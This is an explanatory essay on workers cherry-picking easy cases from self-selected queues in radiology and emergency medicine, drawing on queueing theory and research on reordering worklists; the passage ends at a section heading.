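# Cherry-picking easy cases from queues where reviewers choose their own work

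## Who picks the next case, and what counts as cherry-picking

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, has a list of unread CT studies. Most are normal and will take about three minutes each. One shows old surgery, unusual anatomy and several lesions to measure, and it probably won't lead to a firm diagnosis. It will take half an hour and carries far more legal risk, but it pays the same as a normal scan. These details come from *On Cherry-Picking the Easy Radiology Reads, Part 1* (2011), a column for working radiologists in Diagnostic Imaging. In radiology, cherry-picking means reading the quick scans and leaving the difficult ones for somebody else.

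The list in this scene is a self-selected queue, meaning that the worker chooses the next item, rather than a rule or a manager. Emergency physicians often work from one too, signing up for their next patient from a screen of people waiting. An approval dashboard, which lists AI agents' actions or finished work awaiting a person's decision, can operate the same way. The reviewer may then face the radiologist's choice between a quick item and a slow one.

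### Three ways of handing out work

What a skipped item costs, and whom, depends on how the workplace distributes its work.

When doctors work from their own lists, each case is already assigned to one doctor, who may still change the order. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied about 2.4 million cases read by radiologists who worked this way. A radiologist who puts off a hard scan on such a list still has to read it later, and the patient waits longer.

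People seem to work differently when the backlog is their own. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a Californian emergency department that in 2008 began assigning patients to physicians at triage, the nurse's first assessment, instead of when a bed came free. Physicians could then see their own patients building up in the waiting room, and stays became 10 percent shorter. This is evidence about ownership more than picking, since the department assigned patients under both systems.

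A shared pool is a self-selected queue open to several workers, so when one worker skips a case, another must take it. West Virginia University's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) describes such a platform, where radiologists working from home log in and choose from the available scans. A radiologist who skips a scan there avoids it entirely. The patient still waits, and a colleague ends up with the half-hour scan and, if the practice counts scans, looks less productive. Elizabeth Bergey, a radiologist who heads a physician group, complains in Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* that picking inflates the picker's apparent output and deflates everyone else's.

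There is some evidence for that, though not all of it is strong. RSNA Daily Bulletin (2021) reported that after an academic radiology department partly automated its assignment of scans, hourly output rose for the four radiologists who had produced least and fell for the four who had produced most. The top producers may have been taking the best cases before the change, but the result could also be chance, because people with extreme scores tend to score nearer the average next time.

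A better clue comes from an emergency medicine study of nearly 300,000 patients and 62 physicians at one hospital, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The physicians' preference for certain kinds of patient disappeared when only one of them was on duty. A physician working alone had no colleague to leave a patient to, so the pool was in effect that physician's own list.

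In the remaining arrangement, software or a manager assigns items to a worker one at a time, so the worker can't choose or skip any. *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions* (Law, Terzic and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system at a cancer centre, where software distributes unreported CT examinations to available radiologists according to patients' upcoming appointments. Whoever writes the assignment rule decides who waits, and a bad rule harms patients and any worker who gets an unfair share of the work.

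Workers can still stall when someone else assigns their cases. In *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, Chan (2014) compared how the same physicians worked when a triage nurse assigned their patients and when pairs of physicians divided the patients between themselves. When the nurse assigned patients, physicians kept the ones they had longer than necessary, to look busy and avoid new ones. Chan calls this foot-dragging.

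Many workplaces fall between full assignment and free choice. The Wisconsin School of Business suggests assigning each emergency physician a cluster of rooms and letting the physician decide the order in which to see those patients. A radiology platform can also control how many readers see each scan. *LBA*, a paper on assigning patients to medical professionals, rejects both extremes, showing every reader everything and showing each reader one scan, as impractical.

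### The two conditions

GE HealthCare's *How to Combat Radiologist Cherry-Picking* defines cherry-picking as choosing the case one wants instead of the next one on the worklist. This is slightly too broad, since it includes a radiologist who takes a case out of order because a surgeon is on the phone about it. Under a tighter definition, a worker cherry-picks when they choose an item because it is easier, quicker or better paid for the effort, and the queue's stated rule would have put another item first.

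The rule can order cases by arrival (first-in, first-out), urgency, deadline, or expected time, with the shortest first. In a shortest-first queue, a radiologist who takes the three-minute scan is following the department's rule.

Computer logs record the order of work but not the reasons for it. Ibanez and colleagues count a deviation whenever a doctor takes a case other than the first in the queue, whatever the motive, so their deviations include cherry-picks but also much else. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) measured how far emergency physicians lean towards easier patients as workload rises. They called this tendency task completion bias and then, in the published version, task completion preference. Their measure does not depend on whether the easier patient was next in line, so strictly it does not count cherry-picking itself either.

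### Easy in which sense?

An easy item can be short, low in mental effort, low in urgency, or well paid per minute. These traits often go together, but not always, and different studies have measured different ones.

Ibanez and colleagues used expected reading time, which they calculated separately for each doctor, as KC and colleagues point out. One radiologist's shortest case may therefore not be another's, and a short case isn't necessarily simple.

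KC and colleagues define an easy task as one that takes less time and less mental effort. But for the emergency department they used acuity, the triage nurse's rating of how serious the case is, and counted the 18 percent of patients with low acuity as easy. Acuity works reasonably well as a stand-in for time. At the average workload of about four patients per physician, their model implies that a low-acuity patient stays a little over half as long as a high-acuity one. Using acuity also assumes, plausibly, that low-acuity patients take less mental effort.

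A study of trainee emergency physicians bears more directly on mental effort. According to Core EM, a teaching site that summarises it, trainees signed up fastest for ankle injuries, allergic reactions and wrist injuries, and slowest for vaginal bleeding, numbness and abdominal pain, though the gaps were only three to five minutes. The researchers suspected that trainees preferred simpler workups and less diagnostic ambiguity. Core EM adds that some may have been avoiding an uncomfortable conversation, which is a different kind of difficulty.

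Pay is another factor. The researchers in the West Virginia University account looked at what a scan earns relative to the labour it takes. US payers assign each medical service a credit called a relative value unit, and a high enough credit can make even a long scan pay well for the time it takes. In the opening scene, the normal CT earns ten times as much per minute as the messy one.

The same platform shows why urgency shouldn't be treated as a single scale. Its "expedited" scans have low clinical urgency, but the patient may be waiting to go home while another patient needs the bed. A radiologist who passes over such a scan may correctly judge that nobody's health is at stake and still delay both patients.

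In each of these senses, the worker is guessing from a few clues. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2015) reports that physicians at one hospital saw a patient's last name, age, sex, urgency score and a phrase giving the reason for the visit before they signed up for that patient. Innes, Andruchow and colleagues (2018), in *Do doctors cherry pick?*, focus on that phrase and start from the concern that seeing it in advance lets physicians cherry-pick.

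### Borderline cases

Taking patients in order of urgency rather than arrival is not cherry-picking. Emergency departments commonly score patients from 1, the most urgent, to 5. A physician who takes a level 2 patient ahead of a level 4 patient who arrived two hours earlier is following the rule, even if the level 2 patient turns out to be simple. The physician would be cherry-picking if they took the level 4 patient first because that case will be quick.

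Cherry-picking is harder to identify when a physician chooses between two level 3 patients. Niewoehner (2023) notes in *Physician Discretion and Patient Pick-up* that emergency departments, unlike most queues, leave physicians some discretion over whom to pick up. If the department has no rule for choosing between patients at the same level, taking either one breaks no rule. Where a physician is assigned also matters. The hospital that Song and colleagues studied typically treated level 4 and 5 patients in a separate rapid-care area, where a physician on duty could see easy patients all day without having picked any of them.

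A neuroradiologist who takes the brain scans isn't cherry-picking if the department routes brain scans to neuroradiologists. Without such a rule, it is harder to tell, because expertise is one of the things that make a case easy. *Association of resident characteristics with patterns of patient self-assignment* (2021) linked trainees' backgrounds to the patients they chose. In a review of the paper, McCoin gives the example of surgery trainees working temporarily in the emergency department who sign up for patients with cuts that need stitching. If they do this because the work is familiar, and someone else was next, it meets both conditions for cherry-picking. The choice may benefit the patient with the cut, but it doesn't benefit the patient who was next.

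If cherry-picking is defined by motive, grouping similar cases usually doesn't count. Radiologists in *Discretionary Task Ordering* favoured cases like the one they had just read as well as cases they expected to finish quickly, and only the second preference is about ease. But a group can also consist of easy cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software offered a tab containing only the examinations that an AI system had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all of those first, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly because joint review of suspicious cases went more smoothly when all the readers had used the same viewer. An observer who saw only the reading order would have called it cherry-picking. The habit also disrupted the comparison between AI-supported and ordinary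 reading, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

Cherry-picking is hardest to judge at the end of a shift. At Chan's hospital, physicians were expected to finish with any patient they accepted, because information gets lost when one doctor hands a patient to another. They often stayed two or three hours late, unpaid. A physician who avoids a complicated patient near the end of a shift may want to go home, or may want to spare the patient a handover. Only the first motive makes it cherry-picking, and only if that patient was next, but the record doesn't show the motive.

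The studies also disagree on how often it happens. Chan found that physicians accepted fewer patients near the end of a shift, and that any selection of healthier ones was negligible compared with the change in length of stay. The study in NEJM Journal Watch found that physicians did see younger, healthier patients late in the shift, with more clear-cut complaints such as wounds. Both can be true, since a real increase in healthier patients may still be small compared with a large change in length of stay. In some departments, physicians who take simpler patients late in a shift are following the schedule. HealthLeaders describes a "waterfall" schedule in which a physician moves to a secondary role partway through the shift and from then on takes less complex new patients, who can leave before the shift ends.

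### Active and passive picking

Bergey distinguishes two kinds of cherry-picking. Active pickers jump around the list and take the cases they like. Passive pickers avoid opening a case they dread by slowing down or looking busy until somebody else has dealt with it.

Bergey calls a case that radiologists avoid a "stopper case". It stays at the top of the list until one of the colleagues unkindly known as "garbage cans" takes it. Different radiologists who had been waiting for it to clear then take the next five cases almost at once. Typical stoppers are chest CT scans without contrast dye and thyroid ultrasounds. Years earlier, *Cherry picking* (Weiss, 2008), a satirical editorial by a radiologist, offered a similar test, treating more than 20 high-resolution chest CTs in a row on the worklist as conclusive evidence of cherry-picking.

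Passive picking is much harder to prove than active picking, which leaves a record of cases taken out of order. A passive picker waits until someone else has taken the hard case, and so may take every case from the top of the list without ever deviating, in the sense that Ibanez and colleagues use. This still fits the definition of cherry-picking if we apply it at the moment when the worker was free to start and didn't. Chan calls it "free-riding" when emergency physicians wait for a peer to pick first.

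### Measuring the effects

Throughput is the number of items a worker finishes per hour or shift. In one hour, a radiologist could read twenty normal CTs at three minutes each while a colleague reads two messy ones at thirty minutes each, for throughputs of 20 and 2. Complexity-adjusted throughput weights each item by how much work it demands. If the weights are minutes, both radiologists score 60. The adjustment depends on accurate weights, however. If the weights are payment credits and both kinds of scan earn equal credit, the ratio is ten to one again. Health Imaging reports that Bergey's practice gives credit in minutes for this reason.

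Turnaround time runs from an item's arrival to its completion, so it includes both the wait and the work. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* notes that reading times on the West Virginia researchers' platform were short compared with overall turnaround, so in radiology, turnaround depends mostly on how soon someone picks up the scan. When workers repeatedly pass over an item, its wait keeps growing, which is called ageing.

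Studies of emergency departments measure patients' time from different starting points, which affects what the studies can detect. Song and colleagues timed patients from their arrival at the department. KC and colleagues timed them from when a physician picked them up, and this time averaged 3.2 hours. Their main measure of productivity therefore excludes the extra time that a passed-over patient spends in the waiting room.

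## What taking short items first does to output and waiting

A radiologist who skips a half-hour scan to read ten short ones may be helping most of the waiting patients. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a strong case for taking short items first. The case is the same whether a department orders its list shortest-first or a reviewer cherry-picks from a first-in, first-out list, whatever the reviewer's motive.

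### Three items and no new arrivals

Suppose three items are waiting and nothing else will arrive. In order of arrival, they need 20, 5 and 2 minutes. A reviewer who works first-in, first-out starts them after 0, 20 and 25 minutes, so the average wait is 15 minutes. A reviewer who works shortest-first starts them after 0, 2 and 7 minutes, so the average wait is 3 minutes. Both reviewers finish everything at minute 27.

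Taking the shortest items first gives the lowest total wait because each item delays everything behind it by its own length. When a longer item is directly ahead of a shorter one, swapping them adds the shorter item's length to the longer item's wait and takes the longer item's length off the shorter item's wait. Every such swap lowers the total wait, and none remain once the items run from shortest to longest.

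At minute 7, the shortest-first reviewer has finished two items and the other reviewer hasn't finished any. By minute 27 that lead has gone.

### When the long item should go first

A simple average treats a minute of delay as equally bad for every item, which is often wrong. Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single-stage production*, gave each item a weight for the cost of each minute of delay. Smith's rule divides that weight by the number of minutes the item should take, and the worker starts with the item that has the highest result. Queueing theorists call this the c-mu rule, where c is the cost of delay and mu is the speed of service (one divided by the expected time). According to *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), the rule still minimises the expected total cost when service times are random, as long as their averages are known.

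Suppose a minute's delay to the 20-minute item does 12 times as much harm as a minute's delay to either of the others. Its score is 12/20, or 0.6. The two-minute item scores 0.5 and the five-minute item 0.2, so the longest item goes first. Waiting in this order does 42 units of harm in total, compared with 86 for shortest-first. If the delay did only nine times as much harm, the long item would score 0.45 and the two-minute item would go ahead of it.

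Ranking by importance alone can also be a mistake. In *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, Harchol-Balter and Scully consider a system where the most important jobs are all long and some less important ones are very short. Strictly favouring the important jobs may then lose value, because the system could have finished several short jobs while barely delaying the long ones.

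The rule needs care when the harm from delay changes over time. A generalised version uses the current harm from delay. In an example from *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025), delaying some jobs does no harm until a deadline and a lot afterwards. A scan that a surgeon needs by three o'clock is this kind of job. The generalised rule moves these jobs up only after they have missed the deadline. In simulations, moving them up earlier substantially reduced the total harm.

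### A queue that keeps up

Most queues keep receiving new items. Suppose one reviewer receives an average of 15 easy items an hour, which take 2 minutes each, and one hard item an hour, which takes 20 minutes. Items arrive at random times, and the reviewer finishes each one before starting another. The work averages 50 minutes an hour, so the reviewer keeps up, but a line still forms whenever several items arrive close together or a hard one is in progress.

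In *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), Cobham derived a formula for the average wait in such a queue when some classes of item go ahead of others. His example was urgent messages overtaking routine ones on a crowded communication channel. Kesten and Runnenburg reached the same formula by another method in *Priority in waiting line problems*. Phipps applied it to repair work in which the shortest jobs go first in *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* (1956).

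The calculation starts with whatever the reviewer is doing when a new item arrives. Half the time, the reviewer is working on an easy item with an average of 1 minute left. A third of the time, it is a hard item with an average of 10 minutes left. Otherwise the reviewer is free. The expected remainder is therefore 0.5 × 1 plus 0.333 × 10, or 3.83 minutes. Cobham's formula is then:

mean wait = remainder ÷ [(1 − A) × (1 − B)]

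A is the share of the reviewer's time spent on higher-priority classes, and B is A plus the share spent on the item's own class. First-in, first-out has only one class, so A is 0, B is 5/6, and items wait an average of 23 minutes. If easy items go first, they have an A of 0 and a B of 1/2, so they wait an average of 7.7 minutes. Hard items then have an A of 1/2 and a B of 5/6, so they wait an average of 46 minutes.

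| Order of work | Easy items wait | Hard items wait | Average over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | 23 min | 23 min | 23 min |
| Easy first | 7.7 min | 46 min | 10.1 min |
| Hard first | 34.5 min | 5.8 min | 32.7 min |

Taking easy items first cuts the average wait by more than half compared with first-in, first-out. Waits are longer under first-in, first-out because two-minute items get stuck behind twenty-minute ones. Harchol-Balter and Scully describe the short jobs as "inheriting" the delays of the long ones.

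Easy items would wait only 1 minute on average if the reviewer dropped a hard item whenever an easy one arrived. Many theoretical results are about a similar policy, shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT), under which the item with the least time left always goes first. Schrage proved that SRPT keeps the line as short as possible at every moment. *Invariance of fluid limits for the Shortest Remaining Processing Time* (2010) recounts this result and describes practical drawbacks, such as inefficiency from frequent switching. Switching is probably worse for people than for computers, since a radiologist who abandons a half-read scan may have to look at much of it again, so the version without interruptions is the better model for reviewers.

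Reviewers can get most of the benefit from a rough sort. *A Simple Method for Reducing Queuing Times in M/G/1* compares full shortest-first order with a rule that has only two classes, short and long, and finds that the two-class rule does very well. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) proposes a similar rule and finds that it tolerates errors in the expected times. A glance at the reason for a visit could be enough to sort patients, if it reliably separates quick cases from slow ones.

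### What the order of work can't change

In an average hour of the example, the 15 easy items wait a total of 230 minutes less, and the one hard item waits 23 minutes longer. But if each minute of waiting is weighted by the item's length, the gain and the loss are equal, because 230 × 2 and 23 × 20 are both 460.

This is an instance of a general result. *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* (Kleinrock, 1965) proves that the sum of each class's average wait, weighted by its share of the workload, is the same under every order in a large family. *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a very short proof for one server. When two neighbouring items swap places, the one moved back waits longer by the other's length, and the one moved forward waits less by the first one's length. Each change, multiplied by the length of the item it affects, equals the product of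 the two lengths, so the changes cancel.

The law also gives the break-even point for the c-mu rule. A hard item in the example takes ten times as long as an easy one. If delaying it does exactly ten times as much harm as delaying an easy one, then easy-first, hard-first and first-in, first-out all result in the same total harm. Easy-first is best when the ratio of harm is below ten, and hard-first is best when it is above ten.

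The order also doesn't change long-run throughput. The reviewer finishes 16 items an hour, because 16 arrive, and is free for an average of 10 minutes in each hour. In *Quantifying the Properties of SRPT Scheduling*, Gong and Williamson illustrate the difference between counting items and counting work by running 20 requests to a simulated web server through four scheduling policies. The backlog in bytes was identical at every moment, but the number of requests in the system never exceeded 3 under SRPT, while it reached 5 under first-in, first-out and 11 under a policy that favoured the longest.

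Kleinrock's law applies only when the worker never sits idle while items wait, never interrupts an item, and takes the same time over each item whatever the order. A reviewer who spends time searching the list for easy items breaks the last condition.

Dijkstra showed that the law can fail when there are several servers, as in a shared pool. His counterexample has two servers and three simultaneous jobs, like two reviewers with items of 10, 10 and 20 minutes. If the reviewers take the short items first, one then spends 20 minutes on the long item while the other has nothing to do, and the work ends after 30 minutes. If one reviewer starts the long item immediately, they finish in 20. The average completion time is the same either way, so short-first gains nothing here. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) proves that with two or more servers, another policy always achieves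 a lower average response time than running the jobs with the least time left. The figures for one reviewer are therefore only a rough guide to a pool.

### A queue that falls behind

Now suppose that 20 easy items and 1.5 hard ones arrive each hour. The easy items take 40 minutes to review and the hard ones take 30. So 70 minutes of work arrives every hour, and the reviewer can't keep up, whatever order they work in.

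A reviewer who works easy-first finishes all 20 easy items in 40 minutes and uses the remaining 20 minutes for one hard item, which makes 21 items an hour. A first-in, first-out reviewer finishes six-sevenths of whatever arrives, or about 18.4 items. The easy-first reviewer looks 14 percent more productive, but neither is working faster. Ignoring random variation, this is how they stand after eight hours:

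| After eight hours | First-in, first-out | Easy first |
|---|---|---|
| Items finished | 147 | 168 |
| Items waiting | about 23 easy and 2 hard | 4 hard |
| Work waiting | 80 min | 80 min |

The 4 leftover items will take as long as the other reviewer's 25. If no more items arrive, each reviewer needs another 80 minutes to clear the backlog, and both end up finishing 172 items.

Taking easy items first also shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for hard ones. Under first-in, first-out, an item that arrives at the end of the eighth hour has about 80 minutes of work ahead of it, whether it is easy or hard. Under easy-first, an easy item waits about 12 minutes on average, however long the overload lasts. A hard item that joins the four already waiting will wait about four hours if the overload continues, because the reviewer finishes only one hard item an hour.

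Cobham's original paper wrongly stated that the formula also worked in a permanently overloaded queue. Cobham corrected this in *Priority Assignment* (1955) after a colleague pointed out the error. According to Kesten and Runnenburg, a class in such a queue has a stable average wait as long as the worker can keep up with the work from that class and all higher-priority classes. The average wait for every other class grows without limit.

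### When a higher count is a real gain

In the overloaded queue, the easy-first reviewer finishes about 2.9 more easy items an hour and 0.29 fewer hard ones, or ten more easy items for each hard item left undone. The higher count disappears if the overload is temporary, because someone finishes the hard items later. If the overload never ends, the higher count lasts, but only because more hard items stay unfinished. That may be worthwhile if ten easy items matter more than one hard one. Complexity-adjusted throughput, which weights each item by the minutes it takes, is 60 an hour for both reviewers.

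A manager who compares counts over one shift could easily mistake this change in mix for extra effort. Researchers can make the same mistake. If workers lean towards easy items when they are busy, their hourly count will rise with workload even if each kind of item takes them as long as before. To show that people speed up, a study has to compare the time they spend on items of the same kind.

In a shared pool, one reviewer's count can rise even when the pool isn't overloaded. Suppose two reviewers share 30 easy items and 2 hard ones each hour. Easy items take 2 minutes and hard ones take 20, so each reviewer does 50 minutes of work. If one takes only easy items, they finish 25 while their colleague finishes 7, but together they still finish all 32. Bergey complained about this distortion in radiology.

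In the queue that keeps up with arrivals, taking easy items first cuts the average wait from 23 minutes to 10, which most patients would prefer. A department could reasonably choose easy-first for that reason if the hard items can safely wait, but doing so would not raise long-run output.

### Starvation and the dispute about long items

An item starves if the worker never gets to it because new items keep going ahead of it. In the overloaded example, hard items wait a long time but don't quite starve, because the reviewer still finishes one an hour. If 30 easy items arrived each hour, they would fill all 60 minutes, and an easy-first reviewer would almost never start a hard one.

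Computer scientists have argued for decades about how serious the starvation of large tasks is. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) lists the fear of it among the reasons computing systems rarely use SRPT (shortest remaining processing time), even though the policy minimizes average response time. *PSBS* (2014) calls starvation worrying, though apparently rare in practice.

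Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, found that the unfairness of SRPT to large jobs was "surprisingly small". Experiments supported this. In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues modified a web server to prioritize requests with little left to send. On a local network, average response times fell by a factor of 3 to 8 when the server was busy. Only the largest request took longer on average, by a factor of 1.2. Gong and Williamson replayed a million requests to the 1998 football World Cup website and found that files of 2.5 to 4 megabytes, about the size of the largest in the data, did slightly worse under SRPT when the server was 95 to 99 percent busy.

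These results are good evidence about web servers, but they are less reassuring about people, for two reasons.

One is the choice of comparison. Bansal and Harchol-Balter compared SRPT with processor sharing, in which a computer divides its effort equally among all the jobs present. Processor sharing is slow for long jobs because every new arrival takes a share of the machine. In the queue that keeps up, it would give hard items an average turnaround of 120 minutes and easy ones 12. Easy-first gives 66 and 9.7, so both kinds do better. But people rarely divide their time among six cases at once. The usual alternative for a reviewer is first-in, first-out, which gives hard items a turnaround of 43 minutes. Easy-first therefore harms nobody in this example when compared with processor sharing, but it doubles the wait for hard items when compared with first-in, first-out.

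The other reason is the mix of work. A hard item's wait under easy-first equals its first-in, first-out wait divided by one minus the share of the reviewer's time that easy items take up. That share is one half in the example, so the wait doubles. At a tenth, the wait would rise by only 11 percent, and at four-fifths it would be five times as long. In many computing workloads the share is small. Harchol-Balter and Scully cite a study of Google's computing clusters in which the largest 1 percent of jobs accounted for 99 percent of the work, so all the small jobs together could hardly delay a large one. Even then, Harchol-Balter and Scully add the condition that the system must not be too busy. On a radiology list where most scans are normal and quick, easy scans could take up a much larger share of the time and delay the hard ones much more.

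Hard items fare worst when the queue is overloaded, although Gong and Williamson note that SRPT minimises the number of jobs that starve. In the overloaded example, the reviewer who takes short items first leaves 4 items waiting instead of 25, but all 4 are hard. If those are also the scans most likely to show something serious, neglecting the fewest patients may not minimise harm.

First-come, first-served is itself a priority rule, one that guards against excessive delay (Greenberger, 1965, *The Priority Problem*). The c-mu rule can offer similar protection if the cost of delay rises as an item waits. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) describes a version for queues in which a model predicts each item's class. The rule scores the oldest item in each class, using its current cost of delay, and serves the one with the highest score. A long item's score therefore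 rises until it goes first, which is the idea behind ageing rules. A worker who picks by ease alone has no reason to return to a skipped case, because waiting doesn't make it easier.

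## The time that choosing takes: radiologists reordering their own lists

In a study of 2.4 million readings, Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists took longer over a case when they read it out of turn, especially when they had picked the shortest case on the list. This contradicts an assumption behind the argument for reading easy cases first, that a scan takes the same time whether it was next in line or the radiologist went looking for it.

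### The doctors and their lists

The radiologists worked for a large company that reads scans under contract. Local Job Network, a recruitment site that summarised the research, reports that each doctor had an average of 5.6 cases waiting, which could be X-rays, ultrasounds, CT or MRI scans. Company policy was to read cases in the order they arrived, but the doctors knew they could choose a different order, and they did so about 42 percent of the time. Ibanez and colleagues found that doctors deviated more as they gained experience.

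The doctors' preferences for short cases and for cases like the last one probably explain only a small part of their deviations. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues report a simple version of the model in their *Online Appendix*, with coefficients of 0.028 for the opportunity to take the shortest case and 0.015 for the opportunity to repeat the last kind. If both are yes-or-no measures, these opportunities raise the chance of a deviation by about 3 and 1.5 percentage points. Doctors also deviated more when their lists were longer or more varied.

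### Separating the choice from the case

Simply comparing reading times for cases read in and out of order would be misleading, because doctors choose when to deviate from the order. A radiologist might skip ahead to a chest X-ray after noticing that the referring doctor has asked a very simple question, but that X-ray would have been quick to read in its turn too. The comparison could also make reading out of order look slower than it is, if doctors do it mostly when they are tired and slow.

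Ibanez and colleagues dealt with this by using instrumental variables. An instrumental variable makes a choice more likely but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. The company assigned cases to doctors' lists at random, so whether a doctor had a tempting case further down was partly luck.

Invented figures can show how the method works. Suppose doctors deviate 45 percent of the time when a tempting case is waiting behind the first one, and 40 percent of the time when there isn't one. Suppose also that readings of the same kinds of case take 0.45 percent longer on average when a tempting case is waiting. If temptation affects reading time only by causing deviations, then the five extra deviations per hundred readings account for the whole 0.45 percent, so each deviation lengthens a reading by about 9 percent.

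In the full model, Ibanez and colleagues estimated two equations together, one for whether the doctor deviated and one for the logarithm of reading time. Both control for the type of scan, the number of images, the doctor, the day of the week, the year, and the length and variety of the list. The two measures of opportunity appear only in the equation for deviating, so they seem to be the instruments. In most versions, the unexplained parts of deviating and reading time have a slight negative correlation of about −0.04. This means doctors deviated a little more often when the reading was going to be quick anyway, so a simple comparison would have understated how much time deviating added.

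I see one weak point in relying on random assignment here.

New cases arrive at random, but what is left on a list also depends on which cases the doctor has already taken. A doctor who takes the short cases all morning will have few left by noon. Adjusting for each doctor's usual speed removes some of this problem, but not the part caused by day-to-day changes in a doctor's habits.

### How much slower

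In most versions of the model, the coefficient on deviating is between 0.08 and 0.09. Reading time is in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.088 means the reading takes about 9 percent longer. Taking the shortest case adds another 0.037. Ibanez and colleagues also varied the gap they treated as a break between shifts, from 20 minutes to eight hours, and the coefficient on deviating stayed between 0.080 and 0.091.

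The estimate was less stable when the authors let the chance of deviating differ by hospital. The coefficient fell to 0.049, or about 5 percent, and the correlation between the unexplained parts almost vanished. The authors count this among the checks that confirm their findings, and it does confirm that deviating slows doctors down, but it also nearly halves the estimated slowdown.

News reports gave a single, larger figure. Zipkin (2017), in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, wrote that tasks took 13 percent longer when doctors set their own order. That figure best matches the coefficients for one kind of deviation, in which a doctor takes a shortest case out of turn. Adding 0.037 and 0.088 gives 0.125, or about 13 percent more time than for a shortest case that was already first in line. The researchers may have reached 13 percent another way, but 9 percent looks like a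 better estimate for an ordinary deviation.

Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, quotes the study's estimate that keeping to the assigned order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3 percent. Those hours equal a little more than one full-time radiologist's working year across the whole company. The data contain about a million deviations, so the loss is roughly 9 seconds per deviation if the readings span one year, or 27 seconds if they span three. A doctor could easily fail to notice a delay that small.

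Deviating slowed experienced doctors less, but the effect shrank slowly with experience. With experience measured in thousands of readings, the coefficient starts at 0.080 and falls by about 0.0003 per thousand. At that rate, a doctor would need roughly a quarter of a million readings before deviating added no time.

The slowdown also seems to carry over into the next few cases. After a doctor read the shortest case on the list, the next case took about 3 percent longer than expected, the second 1 percent longer and the third 0.4 percent longer. However, the share of shortest cases a doctor had read so far in the shift had no clear relation to speed.

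### Similar cases, by chance and on purpose

Radiologists have a good reason to read similar scans together, since a doctor who has just read one knee MRI has the anatomy fresh in mind. Ibanez and colleagues found that this helps when similar cases happen to arrive one after another, but that doctors who grouped them deliberately lost time overall.

According to the coefficients, doctors read the first case in line about 1 percent faster when it was similar to the one they had just read. When they went out of turn to reach a similar case, the similarity cut reading time by nearly 3 percent, but going out of turn added about 9 percent, so they were about 6 percent slower than if they had read an unrelated case in its turn. Grouping similar cases therefore slows doctors less than taking the shortest case, and it might save time if somebody else did the sorting.

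### Is searching the cause?

Ibanez and colleagues attribute the loss to the time it takes to choose. Instead of opening the next case on the list, a doctor who chooses has to look at several cases and decide between them. This can explain the results only if the measured reading time includes the time between finishing one case and opening another.

Searching the list could plausibly explain the delay for short scans. Nine percent of a three-minute reading is 16 seconds, about what it might take to look through a list of six. But 9 percent of a thirty-minute reading is nearly three minutes, and looking through the list shouldn't take longer because the chosen scan is long. Either the percentage is smaller for long scans, or something besides searching slows doctors down. It would be more direct to test whether deviations add more time when lists are longer, but the models in the appendix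 don't include that test.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Batt and Gallino, 2018) gives better evidence that searching takes time. It studied the warehouse of a Californian clothing retailer, where workers looked for garments on racks holding an average of 47 different items. A screen showed each worker a photograph of the garment and which rack to go to, but the time per garment, including the walk, still rose by 16 percent as racks went from 9 items per foot to 22.

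Experienced workers lost 86 percent less extra time to crowded racks than novices did, while the effect of walking distance was the same for both groups. The radiologists' penalty faded much more slowly with practice, which counts slightly against the search explanation. But practice may speed up a warehouse worker's search for one known item more than it speeds up a radiologist's comparison of several cases.

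*What's in a Queue?* (2026), an experiment on how people order their jobs, gives another reason for caution. Hiding the queue from workers didn't change their average performance. If looking through the queue took much time, one would expect them to work faster when they couldn't see it. But newly arrived jobs produced short bursts of productivity, so seeing the queue may have motivated workers enough to make up for the time they spent looking at it.

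### Slower, but perhaps more accurate?

A doctor who spends longer on a scan could be reading it more carefully. The radiologists' reading times can't settle this, because they don't show whether the diagnosis was right. If choosing a case helped a doctor concentrate, the lost seconds might be worth it.

The little evidence on speed and error is inconclusive. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study at a London hospital by the radiologist Stefan Lazic, who matched 57 scans containing missed findings with similar scans that the same people had read correctly. CT scans with a miss had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to report, and the matched scans 25.0. With so few scans, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest effect, and it included only errors that colleagues had raised at departmental meetings.

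*What's in a Queue?* addresses task order more directly. Workers who did easy tasks first made more errors, but individual workers made no more errors when they did so than at other times. Less careful workers may simply prefer to start with easy tasks. If so, banning the practice might not reduce errors.

Grouping can affect accuracy as well as speed, and reading times don't measure accuracy. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, cite earlier research in which reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches reduced the number of women called back for more tests but not the number of cancers found.

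Their own data, from 2.9 million readings in Norway's screening programme, suggest that long batches also have a drawback. Radiologists correctly flagged an estimated 88.6 percent of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 85.9 percent at the 150th, counting only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged. They also raised fewer false alarms as the batch went on, and their median reading time fell from 35 seconds to 23. Faster reading explained only about a sixth of the change in the odds of correctly flagging a cancer.

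### Why doctors might choose anyway

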